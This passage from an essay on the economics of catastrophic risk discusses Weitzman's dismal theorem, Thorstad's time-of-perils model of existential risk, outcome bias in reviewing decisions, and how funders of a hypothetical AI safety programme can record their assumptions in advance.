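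Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. In one common formula, its value is proportional to the inverse square of consumption, so a dollar is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of its former level, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth. Scientists also have to estimate, from limited data, how widely outcomes vary. Because the true spread might be larger than their estimate, extreme outcomes are more probable than they would be if scientists knew the spread exactly, and statisticians call the resulting distribution fat-tailed.

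Suppose each further tenfold fall in consumption is 50 times less probable than the last. Each step then adds 100/50, or twice as much, to the expected value of saving a dollar for the future as the step before it:

2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + …

The sum has no limit, so society should apparently give up almost everything today to protect itself. If each step were 200 times less probable than the one before, the terms would halve each time and the sum would be finite. The theorem therefore depends on how fast the probabilities fall in a range where nobody has data, much as the expected toll of an epidemic depends on the exponent of a power law. An analyst can get a finite answer by assuming a maximum loss, but the answer then depends on the maximum chosen.

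Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of distribution matters a great deal but found that the theorem fails in a wide range of cases, because it requires both a fat enough tail and a strong enough aversion to extreme poverty. The value of a statistical life gives a reason to doubt that people are that averse. People who will pay only $90 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death do not treat their own death as an infinite loss, and it is not obvious why a government should do so on their behalf.

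Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular formal version, and the basic idea still holds despite the criticism. An analyst who cuts off the distribution at the worst outcome that seems realistic may discard most of the expected loss. This is the mathematical form of Farber's complaint about floors and ceilings. For a catastrophe that kills everyone, though, the number of living people limits the loss. The infinite sum is a problem only if analysts also count an unlimited future or give extinction an unlimited penalty.

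### Thorstad's model of a risky future

Future generations can make the loss enormous only if they are likely to exist. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, points out that people who think extinction is probable this century often assume a very long future, and that these two beliefs pull against each other. The argument uses a simple model, which Thorstad takes from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century of human life has the same value v, and each century carries the same risk r of extinction. Humanity enjoys the i-th century only if it survives all the centuries up to and including that one, so the expected value of the future is

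v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, this is 0.8/0.2, or only four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1%, it is 999 centuries' worth.

Now suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of survival rises by f × r. Surviving gives humanity this century and the expected value of the later ones, v + v(1 − r)/r, which simplifies to v/r. The programme is therefore worth

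f × r × v/r = f × v

The level of risk cancels out, so halving a risk of 20% is worth exactly as much as halving a risk of 2%, because the more dangerous world also has a shorter expected future to save. Under a constant 20% risk per century, a catastrophe destroys five centuries of expected value. Counting the future therefore lowers the break-even reduction in risk fivefold instead of a trillionfold, and the test can again distinguish worthwhile measures from others.

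Many people who think the risk is high reply that it will not stay high. Humanity may be passing through a "time of perils", in which it has dangerous new technologies and has not yet learned to control them. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% if the danger later falls:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 20 centuries |
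|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 3.0v |

With a constant risk, the same cut would be worth 0.1v. The future can therefore be worth a great deal if the dangerous period is short and the safety that follows is extreme, but Thorstad doubts both conditions. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from natural hazards this century at only 1 in 10,000, out of a total risk of 1 in 6. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, richer societies spend enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad answers that the danger in this model comes from consumption, while most pessimists attribute it to technology, and that governments may not spend as wisely as the model requires.

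The 2022 paper sets aside the possibility that advanced AI might end the danger by controlling every other risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, relies partly on that possibility. It also argues that humanity goes through the arrival of superintelligent AI only once, whereas nuclear war can threaten every century, so people who survive the transition may not face the same risk again. The reply gives a 5–10% probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival.

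Even a small probability of this kind changes the result. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% forever and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.1% after this century. A catastrophe now would destroy five centuries of value in the first case and 1,000 in the second. The average is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1,000, or about 105 centuries, nearly all of it from the less probable case. With a 0.5% chance of lasting safety, the average would be only 10 centuries, and with a 50% chance it would be about 500. When a commenter asked why the author had chosen 5% instead of 0.5% or 50%, the author said it was a subjective judgement.

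The reply is persuasive against the assumption that the risk stays constant for ever, which few people would defend as a forecast. But it relies on another untestable assumption about the risk in distant centuries. An evaluator can avoid choosing between them by using the benefit to living people as one of Sunstein's floors. If future lives are worth having, a programme that repays its cost through present lives alone passes under every assumption about the future. A programme that passes only because of people born in a thousand years depends on numbers like the 5% above.

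### Judging a decision by what people knew at the time

Suppose the US government spends the $400 billion and no catastrophe happens that decade. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, there was about a 98% chance of that outcome even if the programme had never existed, so it is almost no evidence that the money was well spent. It would be outcome bias to praise the decision because no catastrophe happened, or to condemn it because one did. A fair reviewer would ask whether the estimates fitted the evidence available when officials made them, and whether a cheaper measure would have reduced the risk as much.

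This standard can be used to excuse any decision. Break-even analysis makes that easier because the required effect is often so small that nobody can observe whether the programme achieved it, and the people seeking the money usually choose the assumptions. Officials who ignored a hazard can also defend themselves by saying that nobody knew about it at the time, even if they never looked. A reviewer therefore has to ask both what the decision-makers knew and what they could have found out at a reasonable cost.

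Outcomes still count as evidence when they are surprising. Suppose officials put the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000, and past experience suggests that one such estimate in ten is badly wrong, with a true chance of 1 in 10. If the disaster happens within the year, the probability that the estimate was one of the bad ones rises from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.1)/(0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 92%

The officials may have been unlucky, but they were much more likely to have been wrong. If the year passes quietly, the probability that they were wrong falls only from 10% to about 9%. A disaster can therefore be much stronger evidence against an assurance of safety than a quiet year is for it. If a catastrophe leaves survivors, reviewers should investigate the claim that "we could not have known" before they accept it.

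Funders' decisions are easier to review if they write down their assumptions beforehand, as Sunstein recommends, along with the results that would lead them to stop. LaTourrette and Willis similarly advise the government to plan the evaluation of a security programme before it begins. A funder of the $10 billion AI programme might record the required reduction of 1 in 50,000, the safeguards it expects developers to adopt within three years, and how well those safeguards should work on unfamiliar tests. If developers adopt none of the safeguards, the funder will know the programme is failing without waiting for a catastrophe. If they adopt all of them, the funder must still judge how much the safeguards lower the risk, but a reviewer can check every earlier step.
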